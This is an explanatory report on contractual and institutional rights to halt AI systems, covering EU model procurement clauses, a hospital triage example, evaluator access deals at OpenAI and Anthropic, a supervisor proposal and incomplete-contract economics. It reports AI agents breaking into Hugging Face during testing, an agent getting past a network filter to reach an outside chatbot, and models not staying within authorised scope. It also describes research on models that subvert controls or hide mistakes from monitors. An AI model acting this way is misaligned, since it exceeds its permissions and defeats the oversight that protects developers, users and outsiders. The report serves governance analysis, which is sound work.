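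The Commission's audit terms let the buyer appoint an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. But a safety breach doesn't by itself entitle the buyer to another audit, so a buyer that audited the system in January may have to wait until the following year to audit the system again after a failure in March. It can still demand the information needed to show compliance at any time. The repair deadline applies when the supplier breaks its obligations under "this article", which could mean only the duty to cooperate with audits, so a buyer should replace those words with "these clauses".

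The two sets also differ on when the supplier's duty to correct begins. The Commission's clauses state the duty in full, so the contract binds the supplier regardless of when Article 20 takes effect. The Society for Computers & Law's clauses require the supplier to comply with "the requirements of Art 20", and a supplier could argue that Article 20 requires nothing before December 2027. Adding "as if it already applied" would prevent that argument. A drafting note in the same set attributes the Article 20 duties to the customer, although the Act places them on the provider, so buyers should copy only the clause.

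The Commission also publishes a light version of its model clauses for systems that aren't high-risk. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells expects most public purchases to use it and criticises it for lacking default terms on correction and audit. His criticism appears to concern the 2023 edition. The light version now requires immediate correction, according to *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. It still lacks the comprehensive audit terms found in the high-risk version.

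### A hospital triage system

Suppose a public hospital in the EU buys a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The contract combines the Commission's terms on logs, correction and data with the Society for Computers & Law's terms on suspension and termination, and adds new terms on payment and rollback. The Commission's template leaves a blank for the accuracy requirement, and the parties agree that the system may underrate the urgency of no more than 5% of patients. The figures in this case are illustrative.

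The hospital treats 300 emergency patients a day. Each week, a senior nurse reviews a random sample of 200 without seeing the system's ranking, and the hospital counts how many the system underrated. The agreed error rate is 5%, or ten errors in 200, but samples vary, so the contract sets the trigger at 18. A system with a true error rate of 5% would reach 18 in only about 1.2% of weeks. If the true rate rose to 10%, the count would reach 18 within two weeks more than 90% of the time. Under the contract, reaching the trigger is a material breach whether or not the supplier is at fault. The hospital can also suspend the system at once, without waiting for a sample, if the system may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

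In the first week of March the nurse finds 14 errors, which could easily be chance. The following week she finds 21. The system has been online throughout, so an ordinary promise of 99.9% availability would give the hospital no remedy. National Law Review calls such a system "functionally impaired" and recommends service levels that also cover error rates.

The nurse in charge presses the stop button, and the staff start ranking patients by a rehearsed paper protocol. They first recheck everyone in the waiting room whom the system ranked as less urgent. Patients who have already gone home are a larger problem. The system ranked about 4,200 people in those two weeks, and at the error rate in the samples, it underrated the urgency of roughly 370 of them. The hospital needs the logs immediately to find the patients most likely to be in danger, so the contract should include the Commission's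 optional clause on real-time access.

The hospital sends the supplier written notice the same day, with the sample results, the model version and the time of the halt. Once Article 26(5) applies, the hospital will also have to notify the regulator. That will probably be in December 2027, because emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, though the later date could apply if the system is also part of a medical device. Until then, the hospital's contract should specify who informs the regulator and whether the supplier must warn other hospitals.

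The supplier suspects its February update and offers to restore the previous version. The hospital first has the supplier run that version on the 400 reviewed cases. It makes 33 errors, compared with 35 for the current version, so rolling back would barely help. The cause turns out to be the closure of a nearby hospital, which has sent many more elderly patients to this one. The supplier adjusts the model and delivers the repair after 14 days.

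In the dispute over money, the supplier argues that it built the system for a different mix of patients, and the Commission's clauses do tie accuracy to the intended purpose. The hospital can answer that the contract described the purpose as emergency triage, with no limit on age. The fee stops while they argue because the trigger doesn't depend on fault.

The system stays off for 24 days. The supplier's fee is €1,000 a day, and manual triage takes 25 extra nursing hours a day at €50 an hour. The hospital saves €24,000 in fees and spends €30,000 on nurses, a net cost of €6,000. Under a minimum commitment with no safety exception, it would have saved no fees, and the halt would have cost €30,000. The Commission's clauses also provide that, unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier can't charge extra for the repair.

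The supplier has reason to worry, because the hospital's own nurse does the count that determines whether the fee stops, and experienced nurses can disagree about a patient's urgency. The contract could let the supplier see the anonymised cases and have an independent clinician review some of them. The hospital would withhold the fee during the review and pay the withheld amount if the review brought the count below 18.

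Manual triage also lets the hospital test the repair safely. For ten days the repaired system ranks the same patients as the nurses, but nobody acts on its rankings. A senior nurse reviews 600 cases and finds that the system underrated 17 patients, or 2.8%. If its true error rate were still 5%, the chance of 17 or fewer errors would be less than 1%. The hospital restarts the system on day 24, but nurses still check the ranking of every elderly patient for the first month.

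If the repair had failed, the hospital could have ended the contract on day 30. It would have received the logs and its patient data in a usable format, but the Commission's clauses would not have entitled it to the adjusted model. The hospital could also have used the 600 reviewed cases to test a replacement system before letting it rank any patients.

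## Boards, evaluators and outside supervisors

A hospital can switch off its own triage system but has no say over the supplier's laboratory work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing and had no deployer. Halting such work requires someone with authority inside the developer, such as a board committee, directors chosen by a trust, or an outsider whose orders the developer has agreed to follow.

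### Committees and trusts

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power of this kind. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It gave undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California so that they would not oppose the change. The undertakings allow the committee to require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters.

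The committee doesn't have to wait for a trigger, so its power over releases is closer to a residual control right than to a contingent one. Its power before release is less clear. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, so it could argue that it may require a pause in training as a safety measure. But the undertakings mention halting only in connection with release. The committee also depends on the company's staff for information, so when on-call staff let the cybersecurity evaluation continue on 27 June, it could have overruled them only if somebody had told it about the alert.

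The attorneys general give the committee some outside backing, because they can go to court if OpenAI ignores its undertakings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November 2026, in a case in which Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But a lawsuit is usually too slow to stop a system that is misbehaving now.

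Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company less directly. Its trustees have no financial stake in it. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. They can therefore choose directors who take safety seriously, but they can't order anyone to stop a training run. They would have to persuade the board or replace directors, and an AI agent can do a great deal of damage in the time that takes. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trustees' powers without their consent.

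### Stops that OpenAI has used

OpenAI halted some of its own work in the summer and autumn of 2026. After tracing the Hugging Face attack to its agents, it paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks, and Axios reported it on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

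A broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised.

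In each case, the company stopped its own systems. The published accounts don't make clear whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered any of these stops or management acted alone. The shelved release most closely fits the committee's stated power.

The pauses weaken the argument that a right to halt training would be unworkable, since a leading developer interrupted its most important work for weeks and stayed in business. A contract could also copy the distinctions OpenAI drew between training for deployment and other training, and between tool use and plain text. But OpenAI alone decided when to resume. It said it would lift the September pause once it was confident it had added enough safeguards, and nobody outside the company can verify its confidence. The agent got past the network filter 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. This may have happened in a different run,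 but it suggests that the company's own test for restarting was not strict enough.

In February, Anthropic dropped a general pledge to pause. It later made narrower pauses, suspending outside cybersecurity evaluations and putting its riskier training environments on hold for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### METR's access at Anthropic

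In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. These "embedded" evaluators work inside the developer's offices and systems, whereas most earlier evaluators tested a finished model from outside.

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models, had previously worked under much more restrictive terms. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post about testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

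METR's October arrangement with Anthropic goes much further. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

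The exclusion of customer data matters for breaches that happen outside the laboratory. If the freight company's booking agent ran on an Anthropic model and opened the payroll, METR probably couldn't read Anthropic's records of the session, so the freight company would have to supply its own.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Expanding rights in stages lets a developer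 build trust with a new evaluator, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to avoid offending the company that will decide whether to expand them.

METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two other sections of the same risk report, one on misalignment (20 October) and one on automated research (5 November). Both came at least seven weeks after the month in which Anthropic issued the report. Reviews this slow can correct a company's account of its risks, but they come too late for a same-day decision on whether an agent should keep running.

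### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers all four, and two evaluators have also published their own terms. The table compares these arrangements with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and developer | What it can examine | What it can publish | Power to stop in the published terms |
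|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, apart from the three exclusions | Findings, with narrow redactions | None |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | What Anthropic approves | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with some evidence removed | None |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | None |
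| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings on released models only | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and the internal workings of models | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's staff | None |

Apollo Research has the most detailed assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether evaluations can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it.

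OpenAI limits the team to agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, according to a statement quoted by thezvi.

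This rule offers some protection against rumours, but it would hamper an investigation like the one into Hugging Face. If an engineer mentions that a team saw strange traffic in May, and only OpenAI has the traffic records, Apollo can't publish the most important fact it has learned without OpenAI's help.

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts these terms with METR's view in October that evaluators should ideally be able to use the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's footnote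 supports the comparison.

Transluce is more candid than OpenAI about the limits of its access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December to study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A longer assessment should follow in early 2027.

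Critics have focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme a retreat. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That would be a good defence of a pilot programme, but Altman promised more than that.

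### From a finding to a halt

None of the published terms lets an evaluator halt an AI system. Transluce's list covers access, payment, staff, escalation and publication, but includes no right to restrict or halt a system. OpenAI's protocols have sections on scope, security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but none on halting. Reuters' account of METR's terms at Anthropic mentions no such power. The full contracts could contain more, but a company announcing its commitment to outside scrutiny would have little reason to hide an evaluator's right to halt its system.

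At OpenAI, however, the findings reach a body with some power to halt an AI system. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee if they can't be settled at a lower level. Infobae reports that the committee will have the full reports and can talk to the evaluators. The committee can therefore get information that doesn't come from OpenAI's staff.

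This matters most for models that OpenAI has not released, because Transluce cannot publish results about models in internal use. If Transluce found that one of them hides its mistakes from the company's monitors, it couldn't warn the public, and only OpenAI's management or the committee could act. The published terms don't oblige the committee to respond. A contract could require the committee to answer a serious finding in writing within, say, five days, and to pause the activity in question if it misses the deadline.

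### Negotiating the right to publish

Evaluators that don't yet have the right to halt a system exert pressure mainly by publishing, so they and developers have bargained hard over what they can publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence the month before. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and the METR agreement followed a week later.

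Anthropic disputed parts of this account. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved approval rights for new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

The companies' main worry was that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Some precautions are reasonable, but the details that reveal how a model was trained may also explain why it is dangerous. If the developer alone decides which passages are secret, it can remove the evidence and leave a conclusion nobody can test. The parties could let an independent lawyer with technical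 advice read each disputed passage and decide whether a summary would protect the secret.

An evaluator may also soften its report without being asked. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, stood by their report on the Hugging Face incident and said that, apart from confidential redactions, OpenAI's edits removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction choices reflected a fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They had also depended on OpenAI for time and data. The company first planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only for the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

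Ordinary evaluations are also short of time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses such terms loses its access, and the developer can release the model anyway. If evaluators could delay a release until they finished, developers would have a reason to let them start earlier.

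### A supervisor with the power to stop

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving outsiders the power to halt or restrict an AI system. They start from the embedded evaluator and add what they think Anthropic left out when it cited bank supervision as its model. A bank's supervisor doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill for its pay. It can escalate a concern from a question to a warning to an order, and finally to action, such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

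In the proposal, each leading laboratory would have a permanent team of supervisors with the same access as an employee. The participating laboratories would pay into a pooled fund run by an independent body, so that no laboratory paid its own supervisors. The team would raise a concern first with a designated senior manager, then the laboratory's board and finally the independent body, with a deadline for each step. One person on the team would hold the right to stop. That person wouldn't report to the laboratory's chief executive, and the laboratory couldn't dismiss them.

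The right to stop would cover only a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing.

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the July breach as the reason for the last item. But all three items concern permission to start something, and nobody at OpenAI gave the agents permission to leave their sandbox. Read literally, the list might not have let a supervisor halt the evaluation already running. Adding a fourth item, such as "continuing any run in which an agent has reached a system outside its sandbox", would fix this.

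The paper also lists the rules a contract would need, though it leaves the numbers open. The contract would have to define what evidence is required for a stop and how long the stop may last. An emergency stop would be short, and only the independent body could extend it. The laboratory would have a right to a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode the supervisor would have to give their name and a reason, and the supervisor would publish both. The supervisor would also publish every limit on its access, so that exceptions couldn't increase unnoticed.

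Suppose a contract permits a 72-hour halt when a log entry shows unauthorised access. To extend the halt, the independent body needs written findings from the supervisor and the laboratory's reply. The laboratory can appeal within a day to a panel that must decide within five days. The halt continues during the appeal if the log entry is undisputed, and lapses if the supervisor can't produce the entry.

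The independent body is the weakest part of the design. Under the paper's term sheet, it would have five to seven members from fields such as AI safety, public health, investment and law. It would judge whether companies had properly answered questions about who controls their systems, and it would not inspect models or certify safety. But it would also decide whether to extend an emergency stop, which may depend on technical evidence about what a model has done. It would need its own technical staff, or it would tend to accept the views of whichever side explained the evidence better.

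Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that such a contract is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. They would also delay the power to stop training and releases until a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign didn't fall behind its rivals. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, and they disclose this commercial interest.

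### Dependence and unused powers

Even a well-funded supervisor would depend on the laboratory for access and for the expertise to understand what it sees. The people who can do the work have often worked for a laboratory, or hope to. NPR counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of such companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues want fixed terms, declarations of interest, outside technical advice and a waiting period before a supervisor can take paid work from the laboratory. They expect these rules to reduce the dependence and make it more visible, but not to remove it.

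Organisations can also be captured. Goodfire's assessment will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than \$5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire's work may still be very useful to OpenAI, but it is awkward for Goodfire to report independently on a company that might buy it.

A supervisor may also have enough power and information and still not act. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank, which identified 382 points needing action, 113 of them rated high or critical, according to its 2023 report on the collapse. FINMA used many of its milder powers, including formal enforcement proceedings, but it never withdrew the bank's licence, its most severe power, and the bank failed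 over a weekend in March 2023.

FINMA concluded that it needed stronger tools, including the power to impose fines. This may be right, but the case also shows why a regulator hesitates to use its most severe power. Closing a large bank could have caused the panic that FINMA was trying to prevent, so issuing another warning seemed safer each time than issuing an order. The supervisor of an AI laboratory would face a similar problem if its only serious power were to halt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would need milder powers too.

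Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor's decisions not to act be recorded and reviewed too. Under such a rule, a supervisor who let the evaluation continue after the June alert at OpenAI would have had to write down why. A later reviewer could then tell a reasonable judgement that turned out badly from a failure to investigate. Supervisors who expect blame for inaction may order too many stops, so reviewers should judge the decision by the evidence available when the supervisor made it.

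### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Certain plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the regulator.

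Researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing system and left the others under the old one, in which plants chose their own auditors. The new system assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

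Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They found that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from chimneys, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, at least 52 of every 93 plants with a clean report, or about 56%, were violating the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The experiment shows that better auditing can change audited companies' behaviour as well as the reports about them.

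The researchers changed several things at once, so their study doesn't show that a pooled fund would be enough by itself. Random assignment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy may each have mattered. None of the AI arrangements includes all of these changes. OpenAI pays Apollo Research and Goodfire but not METR or Transluce, though Infobae reports that the latter two may accept computing credits. Anthropic will pay Faculty, Accenture's AI business, directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, the kind of tie that evaluators opposed in a public letter.

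Refusing fees removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. METR raised about \$71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can survive without payment from developers. But it has acknowledged that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with them, because they give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products. Developers also still choose their evaluators, whereas an auditor under the new system in Gujarat could report a violation without worrying about whether that plant would hire it again.

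Random assignment would be difficult in AI evaluation because few organisations can do the work and each specialises. Repeat checks would be easier to adopt. A second team could re-examine a random tenth of the transcripts that the first team cleared. Repeat checks can't settle every disagreement, because two honest experts may differ about whether a model was being deceptive, whereas two good instruments measuring smoke should give similar readings.

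In a later experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists doubled inspections at some plants and had the extra ones assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Using a model, they attribute this to poor targeting and estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The estimate depends on their model, but it supports giving evaluators some freedom to follow their suspicions. Apollo Research must keep to the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, so it may see a warning sign and be unable to pursue it.

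Pooling laboratories' money would stop any one laboratory from threatening its supervisor's budget, but it would still create a bias towards lenient supervision, which would benefit all the contributors. The term sheet in *Who Can Say No?* has investors contribute to the independent body's budget as well. It caps each contributor's share at 20%, so the body would need at least five contributors, and requires two years of funding before the body publishes its first judgement.

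### The White House Accord and state audit laws

Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In it, the companies publicly pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The one-page document doesn't specify how the reviews should work, gives an auditor no power to halt a system, and can't be enforced in court.

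A vague promise can lower expectations. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord but, as thezvi points out, did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access, which the agreements fail to meet.

Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The EU's AI Act encourages large developers to use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 and California's 2026 audit legislation are part of a move to write outside audits into law. A statutory audit can be harder for a developer to cancel than a pilot, but requiring an audit doesn't authorise the auditor to stop what it finds. For that, the law would have to name the actions the auditor may halt, or require the auditor to report serious breaches at once to an official who can halt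 them.

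## Who should hold the right: the economic theory

A developer, a deployer or an outside supervisor could hold the right to halt an AI system, and each would use it differently. Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1980s, mostly in factories and start-up companies. The best holder depends on what each side stands to gain or lose, and on how much each must spend before it knows the outcome.

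### Incomplete contracts

A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation, writing them all down would cost too much, or no court could tell which one had occurred. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it.

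They give the example of a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print one.

In their model, the second run goes ahead whoever owns the press, because both sides know what the run is worth and can bargain at no cost. Ownership affects how they divide the profit, since a printer that can refuse the job can demand more for it. A publisher that expects to lose part of the profit spends less beforehand on making the book a success. Economists call this underinvestment, and it is the main harm from hold-up.

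Grossman and Hart's two managers each choose an investment, $a_i$, before making the later decisions about their firms' assets. Manager $i$'s benefit, $B_i$, is net of the investment's cost and depends on both. If talks fail, the owners make the decisions $d^0$, each in its own interest. If talks succeed, the managers agree on the decisions $d^*$ that are best for both together and split the gain equally. Each manager therefore invests up to the point where

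$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial B_i(a_i,d^0)}{\partial a_i}+\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial B_i(a_i,d^*)}{\partial a_i}=0.$$

Efficient investment would depend only on the second term, because $d^*$ is what actually happens. But the managers give equal weight to $d^0$, the result of a failure to agree that never occurs in the model, because it determines how much each can demand.

The parties should therefore choose the owner whose decisions would distort these investments least if no deal were reached. If decisions about certain assets hardly affect one party, the other should control them. If each firm's decisions matter mainly to itself, the firms should remain separate. In most other cases some distortion remains, because giving control to one side takes it from the other.

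Grossman and Hart also give the example of a power station built beside a coal mine. The station's boiler works badly with impure coal, but the contract can't list every possible impurity. If the station owned the mine, it could order coal from a cleaner deposit. They accept that a contract could instead give the station a specific right to choose where the mine digs, but argue that ownership becomes worthwhile when there are too many such decisions to list. A right to halt an AI system after a breach is a specific right of this kind. It gives the freight company control over one important decision about its vendor's agent without requiring it to buy the vendor.

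Hart and Moore (1990) argue in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* that ownership has an advantage because a firm's owner can dismiss one worker and keep the others, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A freight company without a special clause is in the customer's position, since it can drop its vendor but can't make the vendor replace one faulty component. A right to restrict the system without halting it, by demanding the removal of a tool or a return to an earlier version, gives the company some of an owner's power to change one part and keep the rest.

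Ownership also affects the incentives of people who own none of the assets, as Hart and Moore show for employees. A consultant who spends six months adapting an agent to the freight company's procedures cares who can switch it off, even with no say in the contract.

### When control should shift

An owner normally keeps control until it sells the asset, but the holder of a safety right gets control only after a particular event. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) explain when such an arrangement makes sense. Their model has an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about the money the project earns, while the entrepreneur also cares about private benefits, such as the satisfaction of running a company or the reputation that comes with success.

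The model proceeds in five steps:

1. The parties agree how to divide the project's earnings and who will control it after each possible signal.
2. The investor pays for the project.
3. The true state of the project emerges, together with a signal that either party could prove in court, such as low earnings.
4. The party that the contract puts in control decides what to do, unless the other pays it to decide differently.
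5. The project produces its earnings and private benefits.

Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, illustrates the conflict with an example in which neither the entrepreneur nor the investor always makes the right choice about closing a project. Continuing gives the entrepreneur private benefits worth \$100, and he is entitled to 10% of the project's money. If continuing loses \$200, closing is better for the two parties combined. The investor would close, but the entrepreneur would continue because his share of the loss is only \$20. If continuing loses \$80, it is better for the two combined than closing, but the investor would still close because she ignores the private benefits.

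Control should stay with the entrepreneur if the choice that gives him the greatest private benefit is always best for the two parties together, and with the investor if the choice that earns the most money is always best for them. If neither condition holds, shifting control with the signal may be better, though not always, provided that the signal reflects the true state closely enough. A later comment with the same title, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that the main result on contingent control needs an additional condition.

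The contract must also make the investor willing to pay. If the entrepreneur had all the control and all the earnings, he would make efficient decisions, but nobody would finance him. In Hart's summary of the solution, the parties should give the investor control first in the events where her concern for money does the least damage, then in further events until she expects to recover her investment.

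Renegotiation can correct a bad allocation of control, but it works better when the entrepreneur has control than when the investor does. If the entrepreneur has control and continuing loses \$200, closing would save the investor \$180, and the entrepreneur would agree to close for anything above \$80. If the investor has control and continuing loses \$80, the entrepreneur would have to pay her at least \$72 to keep the project open, and he has no money. Who has control therefore matters most when the other party can't afford to pay for a different decision.

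Lenders use a similar arrangement. Zou's (2026) survey of lending by investment funds, *Private Credit Markets Theory, Evidence, and Emerging Frontiers*, describes covenants that let a lender intervene when a financial ratio crosses a stated level. The lender may know things about a struggling borrower that it couldn't prove in court, so the contract uses a ratio that it can prove. In an AI contract, the provable trigger can be a log entry showing that the agent opened the payroll database.

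Contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists fit the theory fairly well. Hart reports a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 investments in 119 companies. The contracts often shifted control according to measures such as earnings or the approval of a new drug, and investors took full control when a company did badly. The theory also allows for investors to take control when a company succeeds, since the founder may then be the wrong person to run it, but the study found no such pattern. Hart suggests this may be because founders would put less effort into success if it meant losing their jobs.

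Offering control can also signal shared aims. Dessein's *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances* models an entrepreneur who knows more than the investor about how far their aims agree. An entrepreneur whose aims match the investor's loses little by letting her intervene, so he can show that they match by offering her control. In his model, investors who initially know less get more formal control but interfere less in practice. By the same reasoning, a vendor that trusts its agent risks little by offering the customer a right to halt it. A refusal may mean that the vendor doubts the agent, or simply that it fears the customer would abuse the right.

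### A worked example

Suppose a deployer wants to build part of its business around a developer's model. The table gives the payoffs in arbitrary units of money. The outsiders are people who have no contract with either company, such as employees whose payroll records an agent exposes. The developer's loss after a breach could come from legal claims or damage to its reputation.

| | Deployer | Developer | Outsiders | Total |
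|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Continuing after a breach | 8 | −2 | −14 | −8 |
| Halting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After a breach, halting is efficient because continuing would cause a total loss of 8 across everyone affected. If the parties can't renegotiate, a deployer in control would continue because it would earn 8, whereas a developer would halt to avoid losing 2. The developer should therefore hold the right after a breach, as long as the deployer can't buy a waiver.

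Who should hold the right depends on the parties' payoffs, not their roles. In the hospital triage case, the hospital was the better holder because it was responsible for the patients, while the supplier wanted to keep earning its fee. If the developer in the table earned 1 after a breach instead of losing 2, perhaps because nobody would blame it, it would also want to continue, so giving it the right would achieve nothing.

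During normal operation, both parties want the system on. The developer would therefore make the efficient choice in both situations, and Aghion and Bolton's conditions give no reason to limit its right. The reason to limit it is the effect on investment that Grossman and Hart describe.

Before the system can run, the deployer must spend 7 on training staff and rebuilding its software, money it can't recover if the system stops. If the system then runs at the agreed price, the deployer earns 10, for a net gain of 3, and the developer earns 1. But a developer that may halt the system at any time could threaten to do so during normal running and demand a better price. If the two then split the total of 11 equally, the deployer gets 5.5 and loses 1.5 overall. The deployer foresees this and doesn't invest, so the developer also loses the 1 it would have earned.

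A contingent right avoids the problem. The developer can't halt the system until there has been a breach, so it can't threaten a halt during normal operation. The deployer keeps its 10 and invests, and the two companies together gain 4.

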